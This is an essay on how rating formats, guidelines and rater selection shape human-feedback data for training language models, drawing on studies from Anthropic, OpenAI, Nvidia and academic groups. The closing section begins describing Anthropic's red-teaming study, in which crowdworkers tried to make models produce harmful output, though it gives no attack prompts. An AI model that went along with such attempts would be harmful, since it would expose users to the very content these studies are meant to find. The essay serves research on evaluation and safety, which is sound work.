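Anthropic deliberately gave its raters looser instructions than OpenAI did. A long rulebook would have formalized raters' intuitions in advance, and Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) explain in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that they expected human feedback to be most useful where people have intuitions that are easy to elicit but hard to formalize.

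Anthropic's raters typed whatever they liked into a chat window, asking for help, advice or conversation. The model returned two replies, and the rater chose the more helpful and honest one and marked how strong the preference was. The chosen reply became part of the conversation, and the rater wrote the next message. A typical conversation produced about four comparisons. Because raters chose the topic and steered the conversation, one interested in religion could produce a whole series of comparisons about it. OpenAI's rankers mostly received prompts from other people and had no influence on what came next.

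For harmlessness, Anthropic collected separate conversations in which raters tried to provoke the model and chose the more harmful reply. Its raters therefore mostly judged helpfulness and harmlessness separately, while a rater at OpenAI had to decide how to weigh a helpful but risky response against a safe but useless one. Anthropic's researchers mixed the two datasets when they trained the reward model. A reward model trained mainly on one quality did much worse than chance on the other, though larger reward models were less sensitive to the proportions.

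Anthropic also dropped every comparison marked with the weakest available preference and gave the rest equal weight, however strong the preference. Its instructions had told raters to choose a button near the middle if the replies were equally good or bad, especially if both had serious problems. Raters who followed this advice when both replies were bad therefore had little chance of influencing the reward model.

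| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Source of prompts | Mostly customers | The raters themselves |
| Responses compared | Four to nine | Two at each turn |
| Recorded | Scores, yes-or-no labels, ranking with ties | Choice and its strength |
| Used for the reward model | Ranked pairs without ties | Choices above the weakest strength, weighted equally |
| Who weighed helpfulness against harm | Mostly the raters, under written rules | Mostly the researchers, by mixing two datasets |

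Anthropic gave raters a page of expanded instructions, so its question was less open than its reputation suggests. It told them that the assistant should be polite, direct and helpful, as a friend or an expert would be, and should refuse highly inappropriate requests. In one worked example, a user asks for the price of a flight from Dallas to Atlanta. Raters were never to reward a reply that quoted $317, because the model had no access to fares. In another, a user asks how to introduce a dog to a cat. Anthropic rejected a reply in which the model attributed its advice to its son Cody, and praised one that recommended a slow introduction and a veterinarian if serious problems arose. Anthropic was also in touch with its regular raters daily on Slack, where it discussed difficult cases with them.

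Most of this guidance concerns honesty and manner. It covers invented statistics, for example, but includes hardly anything about what a grown child owes an aging parent. Raters did not always follow even the guidance on honesty. The instructions warned them about made-up websites, yet they often preferred replies containing links that did not work. Bai and colleagues had not expected raters to do much fact-checking, and raters could apply the warning only if they clicked on the links.

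The companies also chose raters differently. OpenAI had screened candidates partly for agreement with its researchers. Anthropic looked at how well raters wrote and how varied their conversations were, on the theory that people who held interesting conversations would also judge replies well. When Anthropic's researchers later checked their own labels against the raters' on about 320 comparisons, the two groups agreed only about 63% of the time.

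Bai and colleagues, however, had good reason to distrust agreement as a measure of quality. When they had raters review one another's conversations, those who often discussed difficult topics tended to get lower agreement scores. Dismissing raters for disagreement would therefore have removed some of those working on the hardest questions. Anthropic hoped instead for the "wisdom of the crowd", but at one point about 20 people had produced roughly 80% of the data, so the most active raters had far more influence than the rest.

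### When principles leave the choice open

Neither dataset includes the reasons for a choice, so researchers have to infer what guided it. Buyl and colleagues do this by comparing raters' choices with a list of principles. For each pair of responses, they ask which one follows each principle better, allowing the answer that neither does. The principles can then stand in one of three relations to the pair:

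- **Consensus:** at least one principle favors a response, and no principle favors the other.
- **Conflict:** at least one principle favors each response.
- **Indifference:** no principle favors either response.

A rater needs discretion only when the listed principles conflict or give no reason to prefer either response. In the first case, the rater decides which principle should prevail. In the second, the rater has to choose for a reason outside the list, or for no reason.

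In their example, a tired user wants to know the cause, and the principles are accuracy, referral to experts and reducing anxiety. One response says to see a doctor now and mentions depression, diabetes and a brain tumor. A second also recommends a doctor but adds that the doctor will surely make the user feel better soon. A third tells the user that they are healthy and just need to relax and sleep.

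The principles conflict over the alarming response and the one that prescribes sleep, because referral to experts favors the first and reducing anxiety favors the second. They arguably agree in favoring the reassuring referral over the advice to sleep. Both are soothing, but only the referral sends the user to a doctor, and the advice to sleep presents it as known that the user is healthy. The principles would not favor either of two reassuring referrals that differed only in wording.

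Buyl and colleagues applied the scheme to the harmlessness part of Anthropic's data and to PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset from Peking University. They used 21 principles from *Collective Constitutional AI*, a project that sought public input on how a chatbot should behave, and had OpenAI's GPT-4o judge which response followed each principle better. The principles conflicted on 15 to 20% of pairs. More pairs than that called for discretion, because the cases of indifference did too.

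These shares depend on the list of principles as well as on the data. The researchers point out that adding principles tends to reduce indifference but create more conflict, and that removing controversial ones does the reverse. A company could therefore lower the measured conflict by deleting "protect free speech" from its list, without making any choice between responses easier.

When two principles favored different responses, they calculated how often the raters' choice agreed with each principle. They then used the Bradley–Terry formula, applied to principles instead of responses, to give each principle a weight. In Anthropic's data, rejecting conspiracy theories, avoiding racism and sexism, and rejecting cruelty had the highest weights. Being helpful, being obedient and protecting free speech were near the bottom. No principle won every time, so the raters were not applying a fixed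 hierarchy. The low weight for helpfulness is probably weak evidence of the raters' values, since their task in this part of the project was to identify harm.

### Whether the raters were arbitrary

Buyl and colleagues call a rater's choice "arbitrary" when it goes against a consensus among the principles. Choosing at random would produce arbitrary choices on 50% of the pairs with a consensus. In Anthropic's data, the rate was 28.9%. In PKU-SafeRLHF, it was 14.4% for raters' general preferences, 20.0% for judgments of helpfulness, and 14.0% for judgments of safety.

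"Arbitrary" is too strong a word for what these figures measure. Neither Anthropic's raters nor those who labeled PKU-SafeRLHF had seen the 21 principles. A rater who prefers the advice to sleep may think that chatbots send too many tired people to the doctor. Some physicians might agree, but the choice would count as arbitrary because that reason is not among the principles.

The PKU-SafeRLHF figures give some support to this reading. Raters opposed the consensus more often when judging helpfulness than when judging safety, and the six-point difference is well outside the margin of error. Many of the 21 principles concern harm, and a rater who is asked only which response is more helpful is correct to ignore those principles. Some of the measured arbitrariness must therefore come from raters following their instructions.

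A similar problem affects Anthropic's data. The raters there picked the more harmful reply, and the other reply was counted as preferred. If both replies were harmless, the choice meant little. A single principle is also enough for a consensus, so "be helpful" could form one by itself when none of the other 20 principles favored either reply. A rater looking for harm would have had no reason to follow that principle.

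GPT-4o's judgments are another weak point. Buyl and colleagues concede that deciding whether a response rejects cruelty can itself require discretion, so the model's errors and opinions can make a sensible rater look arbitrary. When they tested GPT-4o as a rater, it opposed the consensus less than 1% of the time, which is expected because the consensus was based on its own judgments.

Even so, other values and an imperfect judge are unlikely to explain every choice against the consensus in Anthropic's data. Raters also get tired, misread responses and click the wrong button. If all of these choices were independent mistakes, two raters judging the same consensus pair would agree only about 59% of the time ($0.711^2 + 0.289^2$). If the choices came from values that many raters shared, agreement would be higher. Having several people judge each pair would help to separate mistakes from principled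 objections, which look the same when there is only one recorded choice and no reason.

### What the raters were there to do

A choice against the developer's principles is an error only if the rater's job was to apply them. Of Coyne's three conceptions of the rater's role, only extension clearly includes that job. If raters supply independent evidence, an unexpected choice is a reason to reconsider the principle, or at least to investigate. If raters have authority, their decision carries weight even when the designers think it is wrong.

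Coyne sees OpenAI's raters as an extension of its researchers and Anthropic's as a source of evidence, partly because of how the companies chose them. OpenAI screened its raters for agreement with its researchers, which makes sense if the goal is to reproduce the researchers' views, but much less if it is to learn something they do not already know. Anthropic did not screen its raters this way.

Coyne recognizes that the classification is a simplification. OpenAI's screening question about cultural groups suggests that it also wanted knowledge its researchers lacked. Anthropic's discussions of hard cases on Slack mixed the researchers' judgment into the evidence they were collecting, although Coyne allows that this may have been necessary in practice. Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI say they are aligning the model to their own preferences, but they also list the preferences of the raters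 and of the customers who wrote the prompts.

OpenAI's raters may not have known which role they had. Coyne points out that an instruction to make sure responses are "helpful, truthful, and harmless" does not specify whose idea of harm to use. One rater might guess at company policy, another follow their conscience, and a third consider what their neighbors would think. Coyne suggests that this confusion partly explains why raters in many projects agree so little. The hypothesis is reasonable, but nobody has tested it on these two groups.

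Anthropic's approach has a different weakness, which is that raters can supply evidence only about something that exists independently of their choice, such as whether advice about a dog works or what a community finds offensive. They need knowledge to judge the advice, and they usually need to be representative of the community to show what it finds offensive. Anthropic's most active raters were a few dozen people recruited from Amazon's Mechanical Turk in the United States and from the freelancing site Upwork. Their choices are decent evidence of which replies users would find useful, but poor evidence of what the public thinks about contested moral questions. Coyne argues that the evidence model does not fit at all where reasonable people persistently disagree and no outside standard settles the matter. In those cases, the designers have to take responsibility for the decision or give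 it to people with some standing to make it.

### How much came from the format and how much from the guidelines

In the example of the tired user, a conscientious rater could reach a different result under each of three sets of instructions, even though the format stayed the same. OpenAI's training instructions put helpfulness first, so a rater could well prefer the alarming response, the only one that offers the possible causes the user asked for. The rules for the final evaluation treat medical advice as a high-stakes domain, so the rater should rank the false assurance of good health last and might rate the other two responses equally. Anthropic's instructions also favored humility and expert advice on important questions, and they mentioned empathy, which would favor the reassuring referral. All three sets of instructions leave some room for judgment.

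PKU-SafeRLHF offers a rough measure of the same effect. Buyl and colleagues ranked the principles by the weight that raters' choices implied, once for their general preferences and once for each narrower question. Asking which response was more helpful reversed the order of about 26% of pairs of principles, and asking which was safer reversed about 32%, although raters chose between two responses in every case. The estimates are imprecise, with standard errors of about four percentage points, and the principles again depend on GPT-4o. They are nevertheless consistent with the experiment on hateful Twitter posts, in which detailed guidelines greatly raised agreement without changing the possible answers.

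The agreement rates, 73% at OpenAI and 63% at Anthropic, don't show that OpenAI's rules increased agreement. OpenAI's figure compares raters with one another, while Anthropic's compares raters with researchers. The prompts and hiring also differed, and neither company tried the other's instructions on its own raters. Ouyang and colleagues call for more study of how instructions and interfaces affect the data.

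OpenAI's guidelines probably explain most of the difference in raters' latitude between the projects on questions the guidelines addressed, such as whether a risky but useful answer should beat a cautious one. The difference was much smaller on contested values, because neither company's published instructions covered them in much detail. Anthropic's format gave its raters one freedom that OpenAI's rankers lacked, which was to choose the subject and steer the conversation. OpenAI's longer rankings let raters express more about the relative merits of responses, but not explain why they preferred one.

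That missing reason also limits what guidelines can achieve. Nvidia could catch editors who ignored a critique by comparing the critique with the edit. A company that receives only "A is better than B" cannot tell whether the rater applied the rules, misunderstood them, or disagreed with them and chose accordingly. It can hire people who tend to agree with it, answer their questions and check a sample of their choices, as OpenAI did. Beyond that, it has to trust that raters chose for reasons it would accept.

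## Scoring on scales, and what changes when the same responses are compared

A score can show whether the better of two responses is any good, which a choice between them cannot. OpenAI did not train InstructGPT's reward model on the seven-point scores it collected, but Nvidia has trained reward models on scores and published both the data and the guidelines. Its work is therefore useful for examining how much discretion a scale gives raters.

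### Five scores for each response

*HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) describes a dataset of 10,681 prompts with two responses each. Most of the prompts came from ShareGPT, a site where ChatGPT users post their conversations. About 1,000 raters in the United States scored the responses from 0 to 4 on each of five attributes.

| Attribute | A score of 0 | A score of 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | Misses the essence of the request | Fits the spirit of the request completely |
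| Correctness | Entirely wrong or irrelevant | Accurate, with nothing necessary missing |
| Coherence | Incomprehensible | Clear and consistent throughout |
| Complexity | Language a child can follow | Vocabulary of an expert |
| Verbosity | As short as possible | Very long for what the user requested |

Under the guidelines, the intermediate helpfulness scores include a 3 for a response with some room for improvement and a 2 for one that misses the user's overall goal in some way. Raters also ticked boxes for particular faults, such as missing information, and marked each response as safe or unsafe, with a single curse word enough to make it unsafe.

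Nvidia had a practical reason to prefer scores. According to *HelpSteer* (2023), which introduced the five attributes, scoring takes work in proportion to the number of responses, while the work of comparing every pair grows with the square of that number, so nine responses need nine scores but 36 comparisons.

The scores train a regression reward model, which outputs five numbers for a response, one for each attribute. If $s_k$ is the raters' score on attribute $k$ and $\hat{s}_k$ is the model's prediction, training reduces the average of

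$$(\hat{s}_k - s_k)^2$$

over all attributes and responses. The error is smallest when the model predicts the average score that such a response would receive. If half the raters would give a reply 4 and half would give it 2, the best prediction is 3, the same as for a reply that everyone finds mostly helpful.

A regression model's scores have a fixed meaning, so a 3 for a recipe and a 3 for legal advice should both mean "mostly helpful". A Bradley–Terry model learns only the gaps in reward between responses to the same prompt, so a response with a reward of 4 on one prompt may be no better than a response with a reward of 2 on another.

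### Where raters put the threshold

The written levels leave raters a good deal to decide. Two raters can both follow the guidelines and still give different scores to the reply that advises against lending money to a gambling brother. One who thinks the user wants to avoid a costly mistake can give it a 4, while one who thinks the user wants to rescue the brother can say that it misses the overall goal and give it a 2.

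Raters who agree on how good each response is can still give different scores. One may reserve a 4 for a reply that nobody could improve, while another gives it to any good answer. This makes no difference in a comparison, because a strict rater is equally strict with both responses. But when a model is trained by regression on the scores, responses to the prompts a strict rater handled have lower scores, and the model can learn that responses to such prompts are worse. Averaging the scores of several raters reduces the problem but doesn't remove it.

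Nvidia used worked examples to bring raters' thresholds closer together. In one, a user asks whether a paragraph contains religious comments, "Yes or No". The answer "No" and a full sentence with the same content both get a 4 for correctness, but "No" gets a 4 for helpfulness and the sentence gets a 3. A rater who finds a one-word answer curt has to disregard that opinion. In another, a user asks for ways to prevent and treat eczema, and the response warns that the user's body and soul may be tainted. It gets a 0 for correctness but a 1 for helpfulness, where many raters would probably have given a 0.

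At first, raters agreed only moderately on helpfulness, scoring 0.47 on a version of kappa that penalizes large differences more than small ones. After Nvidia clarified difficult cases, checked the work and removed unreliable raters, agreement rose to 0.71. Further filtering brought it to 0.79. Agreement on coherence started at 0.17 and never rose above 0.43.

Some of this improvement came from discarding disagreement. Three raters scored each response, and two more joined if the helpfulness scores differed by more than two points. Nvidia then kept the three scores that were closest together. Suppose five raters give a reply 4, 4, 0, 0 and 1. Nvidia would keep 0, 0 and 1, and the reply would count as almost useless. If the last rater had given it a 4, it would have counted as excellent. Across all stages, Nvidia and its contractor discarded about half of the annotations. Wang and colleagues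 acknowledge that some of the disagreement reflected personal preference rather than misunderstanding.

### Who weighs the attributes

When raters give one overall verdict, they decide for themselves how much accuracy is worth compared with clarity. When they give five scores, somebody else has to combine them. For training chat models, Nvidia's researchers used

$$\text{reward} = 0.65 \times \text{helpfulness} + 0.8 \times \text{correctness} + 0.45 \times \text{coherence}$$

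Suppose response A gets 4 for helpfulness and 3 for correctness, response B gets 3 and 4, and both get 4 for coherence. A's reward is 6.8 and B's is 6.95, so training would favor B even though the rater found A more helpful.

The researchers chose these weights because they best separated good responses from bad ones on RewardBench, a benchmark of response pairs in which one is known to be better. When they tested the reward model on RewardBench, they also gave complexity a weight of 0.55 and verbosity a weight of −0.4. A rater who called a response verbose therefore lowered its total, even if they liked long answers. Splitting quality into attributes gives the developer a more detailed record of the rater's opinion, but the rater no longer decides how much each attribute counts.

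The balance between helpfulness and correctness seldom mattered much in this dataset. Their scores had a correlation of 0.94, so raters nearly always found helpful responses correct. Accuracy may have decided most cases, or raters who liked a response may have scored it generously on everything. It is impossible to tell which from the scores alone. None of the five attributes covers kindness, fairness or moral soundness, so raters' views on these could affect the scores only through helpfulness or a broad reading of correctness.

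### Adding a choice to the scores

Nvidia's raters had also compared the two responses, and the company released these comparisons later. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2025) explain in *HelpSteer2-Preference* that each rater first scored both responses, then chose one as slightly better, better or much better than the other and gave a written reason. Raters could declare both responses invalid, but they could not declare a tie. Nvidia hoped that leaving out ties would make them look harder for differences.

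The strength of raters' preferences correlated at 0.90 with the difference in helpfulness scores, which is unsurprising because raters had just written down the scores. Yet when two responses had the same helpfulness score, the combined choices still favored one in 45.5% of cases. Wang and colleagues take this as evidence that choosing reveals finer distinctions than a five-point scale can record.

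With both kinds of data for the same responses, the researchers could compare the training methods fairly. All the reward models below started from the same 70-billion-parameter Llama model.

| What the reward model learned from | RewardBench score |
|---|---|
| Scores on all five attributes | 92.4 |
| Helpfulness scores only | 93.0 |
| Choices, ignoring their strength | 91.5 |
| Choices, weighted by their strength | 92.7 |
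| Helpfulness scores, then weighted choices | 93.7 |

The best model trained on scores and the best model trained on choices performed almost equally well, and combining the data improved on both. A further adjustment to the combined model's weights raised its score to 94.1. Using the helpfulness scores alone worked slightly better than using all five attributes. It also meant that the researchers didn't have to decide how much each attribute should count, which left those trade-offs to the raters.

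The strength of a preference turned out to be worth keeping, though developers usually discard it. If $m$ is 1 for "slightly better", 2 for "better" and 3 for "much better", the weighted method multiplies the usual loss by $m$:

$$L = -m \ln \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_{\text{chosen}}-r_{\text{rejected}})}}$$

A "much better" then counts three times as much as a "slightly better". This also gives more influence to raters who choose strong labels freely, so differences in how people use the ends of a scale affect comparisons too.

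Training a model on raters' written reasons did not improve its accuracy. A model that learned to write out the reasons before naming the better response scored 88.1, while one that learned only to name the better response scored 90.0. The researchers warn that these results come from a small dataset of free-form explanations.

Wang and colleagues conclude that the format matters little as long as training uses everything the raters recorded. This is convincing about competence. RewardBench tests whether a reward model ranks correct code above incorrect code, better answers above worse ones, and refusals above unsafe replies, so two reward models could get the same score even if one favors advice to lend money to relatives and the other favors advice against it.

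### When different people score and choose

Nvidia's raters scored responses before choosing between them, so they could make the choice fit the scores. In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) gave the two tasks to separate groups of workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk. They used 500 pairs of responses from Alpaca-7B, a small model of that year. Thirteen workers scored the 1,000 responses one at a time from 1 to 7. Another thirteen saw the pairs and chose the better response or marked a tie. Both groups had the same guidelines, which mentioned accuracy, coherence and harmlessness and otherwise left the decision to the workers.

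The researchers combined three workers' judgments of each item, worked out which response the scores favored, and compared this with the choices. The results differed on 59.4% of the pairs. When GPT-3.5-Turbo did both tasks on 42,000 pairs, its scores and choices differed on 58%. (The paper's introduction swaps these two figures.)

| Human judgments of 500 pairs | Share |
|---|---|
| Same result in both formats | 40.6% |
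| Tie in the scores, a winner in the choices | 27.5% |
| Winner in the scores, tie in the choices | 17.5% |
| Opposite winners | 14.2% |

The two formats picked opposite winners in only about one pair in seven. In the other mismatches, one format produced a tie and the other a winner, which is a much milder conflict. Some of the ties may come from rounding. In a related analysis, the researchers averaged three scores and rounded to the nearest whole number. If they did the same here, averages of 5.3 and 4.7 would have become a tie at 5.

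Still, reversals were common where they were possible. Both formats produced a winner on 41.5% of the pairs, and the winners were opposite in about a third of these, compared with the half expected by chance. In the reversed pairs, the scores differed by 1.28 points on average, compared with 1.58 where the two formats agreed.

It is less clear how much of this the format caused, since people also disagree when they do the same task. Bansal and colleagues measured agreement within the same format by comparing three workers' majority choice with a fourth worker's, giving half a point when only one side recorded a tie, and found 62.7%. Applying the same rule to the results in the table gives 40.6 plus half of 45.0, or 63.1%. By this measure, switching to another format and another group of people changed the results about as much as asking one more person in the same format.

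The two figures are not strictly comparable, because two groups of three should agree more often than a group of three and an individual. The format therefore probably had some effect. But ordinary disagreement and ties account for much of the 59.4%, so the format overturned fewer than three preferences in five.

### When the same people do both

In *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) had 33 computer science graduate students judge the same responses in both formats. The students scored responses from 1 to 5 and, at a different time and in a different order, chose between them in pairs. Two students judged each of the 720 pairs, which came from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. Dsouza and Kovatchev deliberately left "quality" undefined in the instructions.

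A student's scores and choice gave the same result on 60% of the pairs and opposite winners on about 12%. Two different students who both made choices agreed on 59% of the pairs. One would expect people to agree with themselves more often than with a classmate, so the similar rates make an effect of the format more plausible. The experiment cannot prove this effect because no student did the same task twice, and some might have contradicted themselves just as often without a change of format.

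The format also affected which pairs divided the students. When Dsouza and Kovatchev listed the pairs with the largest disagreements in each format, the two lists overlapped by only about 25%. With just two judgments of each pair, chance explains some of the low overlap. But a developer who discards "ambiguous" items may be discarding some that were ambiguous in only one format.

Dsouza and Kovatchev found no sign that choosing is easier for people than scoring, or more reliable, though developers often assume both. Weighted kappa was 0.48 for scores and 0.43 for choices, and the two formats had similar rates of agreement about which response was better.

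Psychologists have known since the early 1970s that people sometimes choose one option but give another the higher number, a pattern called preference reversal. This is hard to explain if people are only reporting an opinion they already hold, because that opinion should put the options in the same order in both tasks.

### What raters looked at

To learn why the mismatches occurred, Bansal and colleagues had people explain their judgments of another 100 responses. One prompt required a fill-in-the-blank question of 15 to 30 words about two people, using the word "peeling" and mentioning each person only once. Neither response met all these requirements. The shorter one was a question about who was better at peeling oranges. The longer one was a story about two people and an orange that repeated their names several times and gave away the answer.

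The people who scored the responses checked them against the instructions. They gave the short response 4, 4 and 5, and the long one 2, 1 and 2, noting that the long one had too many words and no blank. But two of the three people who compared the responses preferred the long one. One wrote that the long response made a riddle of the task, while the short one was "kind of boring in comparison."

A rater who sees only one response has little to judge it against except the prompt. When a second response is shown, the rater pays attention to how the two differ, for example in charm. Raters also tended to explain their choices at greater length and in more detail when one response was clearly worse. In another case, where both responses were good, the people who scored them wrote mainly about their merits, while those who compared them looked for a small flaw to decide between them.

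The paper's abstract reports that people gave dense responses higher scores but preferred accurate ones in comparisons. In the orange example, by contrast, the people who scored punished density and those who compared rewarded it. These results don't establish a rule about which qualities each format favors, and a handful of examples can't show which pattern is more common.

The researchers also tried a mixed format in which raters saw both responses together and scored each from 1 to 7. These scores implied a different result from the separate scores on 58% of 500 pairs. This suggests that seeing both responses together matters at least as much as whether the rater gives a number or a choice. This effect may also help explain why scores and choices agreed so well in Nvidia's data, since Nvidia's raters always judged the two responses in succession.

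### Whether the trained models differed

Bansal and colleagues then trained one reward model on scores and another on choices. They used labels from GPT-3.5-Turbo because they had too few human judgments for this. For each of 553 new instructions, Alpaca wrote 64 responses and each reward model selected the one with the highest predicted reward. The researchers measured how often people preferred these responses to those from DaVinci-003, an older OpenAI model.

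When people compared responses directly, Alpaca's ordinary responses won 33.9% of the time, those picked by the score-trained model 39.2%, and those picked by the choice-trained model 45.1%. When people scored the responses separately, the choice-trained model lost its advantage, gaining 4.3 points over ordinary responses while the score-trained model gained 5. With 553 instructions, the 0.7-point difference is too small to mean anything. The human evaluation therefore supports the claim that each format favors its own model for comparisons, but not for scores.

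The evidence for the other half comes from tests with GPT-3.5-Turbo as the judge. With a different kind of reward model, the score-trained version won 47.7% to 42.0% when the judge gave scores, and the choice-trained version won 47.3% to 43.9% when it made choices. The pattern also held when the researchers converted the scores to preferences and trained both reward models with the same loss function, so the difference came from the labels and not from the mathematics of training.

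This experiment used no reinforcement learning, and the judge in the clearest tests was the same model that had supplied the labels. Even so, a company that collects choices between responses and then evaluates its model the same way may overestimate the improvement, because both steps favor whatever stands out in a side-by-side view.

### Five layouts of one task

Screen layout can also change labels. Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023), in *Annotation Sensitivity*, recruited 917 people in the United States and randomly assigned each to one of five layouts of a labeling task. All five groups labeled the same 3,000 tweets for hate speech and offensive language, with the same definitions and examples. Each person labeled up to 50 tweets, and three people in each group labeled each tweet.

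| Layout | Hate speech | Offensive language |
|---|---|---|
| Both labels on one screen | 26.8% | 51.6% |
| Two screens per tweet, hate speech first | 29.6% | 58.8% |
| Two screens per tweet, offensive language first | 28.2% | 58.5% |
| Hate speech for all tweets, then offensive language | 33.5% | 54.4% |
| Offensive language for all tweets, then hate speech | 31.8% | 59.0% |

Random assignment makes these differences much better evidence of a format effect than the comparison of Mechanical Turk workers. The single screen produced the fewest labels of both kinds, and Kern and colleagues suspect that most projects use this layout because it takes fewer clicks. When people went through all their tweets twice, they found more offensive language if they looked for it on the first pass, perhaps because they were tired by the second. Depending on the format, a company could have reported that a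 quarter or a third of the posts in this sample were hateful.

Kern and colleagues trained a BERT classifier, which only sorts texts into categories, on the labels from each layout. They did not train a chat model or a reward model, or use reinforcement learning. The experiment therefore shows that layout can affect a trained model, but not how much it would affect a chatbot.

The classifiers gave somewhat different labels to tweets they had not seen in training. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement similar to kappa, was between 0.75 and 0.84 for pairs of hate-speech classifiers. It was only 0.48 to 0.60 for the majority human labels from different layouts. Training seems to have removed much of the variation between layouts. Accuracy varied by only two or three percentage points.

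No classifier did better on test labels from its own layout, unlike the pattern Bansal and colleagues found. This may be because all five layouts required the same decision about a single tweet, while scoring responses and choosing between them direct raters' attention to different things.

Annotation format also affects the labels language models give, so replacing human raters with models does not avoid the problem. In *Reliable but Design-Sensitive*, Reiter, Kern and colleagues (2026) had seven models label the same tweets under twelve designs. The designs varied in whether the models labeled tweets singly or in batches of six, judged the two categories together or separately, and stated their confidence. Labels from repeated runs of the same design agreed closely, with a median kappa of 0.91. Between different designs, the median fell to 0.76.

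The share of tweets that models called hateful ranged from 14.5% to 53.0%, depending on the model and the design. In comparable conditions, that share varied about 1.9 times as much across the models' designs as across the five human layouts, although the designs were not identical. Judging both categories together lowered the share of tweets that people called offensive by 6 percentage points, but raised the share that models called offensive by almost 3. Reiter and colleagues did not train classifiers on these labels.

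### Scores without an opinion behind them

If a score changes with the layout or the neighboring response, the rater may never have had a settled opinion. One test is to show the same person the same item twice. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) looked for such repetitions in two datasets for *Position*, a paper arguing that RLHF may not capture genuine preferences. In PRISM, people scored chatbot replies on a 100-point scale, and in PluriHarms, 100 people rated how harmful prompts were from 0 to 100.

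The researchers counted a rater as inconsistent when two very similar items received scores at least 15 points apart. This happened in 136 of 683 cases in PRISM (20%) and in 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (36%). The PRISM figure is somewhat uncertain because the paper also gives an average difference of 23.7 points across all 683 cases, which is hard to reconcile with four in five of them differing by less than 15.

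For 44 of the PRISM cases, both the prompt and the reply were identical. Ghafouri and colleagues classified 25 of these as non-attitudes, a term from survey research for answers that people give without holding an opinion. People may give such answers to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. In a 1964 study, the political scientist Philip Converse found that people who answered the same political question months apart often gave almost unrelated answers. The PRISM form required a number even when a reply contained little to have an opinion about. One rater scored the greeting "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions.

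They classified another 14 cases as constructed preferences, which people put together on the spot from whatever considerations come to mind. One rater scored the same neutral reply to "Is Kanye a good role model?" twice, giving it 87 one time and 54 the other. The reply can seem balanced or evasive, and a sensible person might see it differently on different days. Here the rater does respond to something real, but the score also depends on what happened to stand out at the time.

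The researchers attributed four of the remaining cases to mistakes in carrying out the task and one to a genuine but unsettled opinion. They distinguish non-attitudes from constructed preferences mainly by whether the content gives anyone a reason to have an opinion, so their finding that all the inconsistencies on generic content were non-attitudes almost follows from their definitions.

Wording also affected the ratings. One PluriHarms rater gave 100, the maximum for harm, to a request for steps to override a reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms. The same rater gave 0 to a request for a plan to raise the reactor's power by manipulating boron levels while suppressing automatic shutdown. Perhaps the mention of power output made the second request look like ordinary engineering. Across the three pairs of prompts the researchers considered equivalent, 17% of the ratings differed by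 more than 30 points.

Removing the most inconsistent raters from PluriHarms reversed the majority's verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. The more consistent half of raters gave harm scores 13.2 points higher on average, so the errors did not cancel out. Demographic, political and psychological traits hardly predicted who would be inconsistent, so a company could not easily screen out such raters before hiring.

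The consistent raters were not necessarily right. Someone who gives every prompt 100 is perfectly consistent and finds everything harmful, while someone who uses the middle of the scale has room to vary in both directions. Part of the link between consistency and severity may therefore come from how people use the extremes of the scale. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering raters in this way would improve a reward model, but the 18.6% figure shows that the majority's verdict on many prompts depends heavily on which raters a developer keeps.

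The researchers also acknowledge that many judgments are stable, especially when one response is clearly better. On the equivalent PluriHarms prompts, 71% of the ratings stayed within 15 points. Even when a preference is constructed, if a rater picks A over B in three contexts out of four, training on that weak preference can be reasonable. They are most concerned about unfamiliar or value-laden questions, where raters are least likely to have a settled view.

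Consistency tests also miss differences in how raters interpret a term. One rater may take "helpful" to mean informative, while another takes it to mean emotionally supportive. If each applies their own meaning consistently, their disagreement will look like a difference in preferences, although they are answering different questions. Detailed descriptions of each scale level, like those in HelpSteer2, partly remedy this by giving raters a fuller shared definition.

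### How a format can create a preference

A rater with no view about lending money to a brother who gambles still has to give a score or pick a reply. Their answer may then depend on which reply sounds warmer or comes second on the screen. In the dataset, that answer looks the same as one from someone who has thought about the question for years, so the format makes the rater appear to hold a value they don't have.

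Nvidia's method of combining choices could produce a unanimous preference even when careful raters saw no difference between two replies. Three to five people compared each pair and could not mark a tie. Nvidia then averaged the three most similar choices. Suppose five raters see no difference and each picks a reply at random as "slightly better". At least three must pick the same reply, so the rule keeps three matching choices and the recorded result is a unanimous slight preference. With only three raters, this happens a quarter of the time.

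This weakens the evidence that choices reveal finer distinctions than scores. HelpSteer2 had an average of 3.41 raters per response, which implies that roughly a fifth of the responses had five raters. If the pairs with equal helpfulness scores had the same mix of rater counts, random picking would produce an apparent preference in about 40% of them, not far below the 45.5% that Nvidia found. The raters were surely not all picking at random, and adding their choices to the scores did improve the reward model. But we can't tell from the 45.5% how many of those preferences existed before the form required raters to choose.

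A developer could find out more by allowing ties, reversing the order of some pairs and repeating a few items. It would also have to use the ties in training, which OpenAI did not do. Nvidia likewise dropped the pairs whose average choice was zero. Scores have an advantage because two replies that both receive a 3 stay in the training data, and a regression model can learn that raters found them equally good.

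## Open-ended red-teaming: raters who choose what the model is tested on

Raters who score or compare responses can only judge answers to questions somebody has already asked the model. In red-teaming, the rater asks the questions and tries to make the model produce harmful or forbidden output, so that the developer can find failures and train against them. If the developer leaves the task open, the rater also decides which harms to look for.

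Raters test the model only for harms they think of. One who worries about scams aimed at old people, for example, can spend an afternoon trying to get the model to write one. Raters usually have much less say over what the model should have answered instead. In some projects other people judge the replies, and at Anthropic the raters doing the red-teaming only pointed out the worse of two replies. Anthropic's raters also chose their own subjects in the helpfulness comparisons, but there they didn't have to decide what counts as harm.

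### Anthropic's 38,961 attacks

*Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) describes how 324 people in the United States, nearly all from Mechanical Turk, attacked Anthropic's models 38,961 times. The instructions told them to make the AI "behave badly" and say "obnoxious, offensive, and harmful things". Anthropic gave them a short list of example topics and asked them to be creative, avoid obvious profanity and keep to one topic per conversation. It didn't require any particular topic and, to protect their well-being, encouraged them to choose topics they could tolerate. Anthropic deliberately left "harmful" undefined because the concept is complex and subjective.

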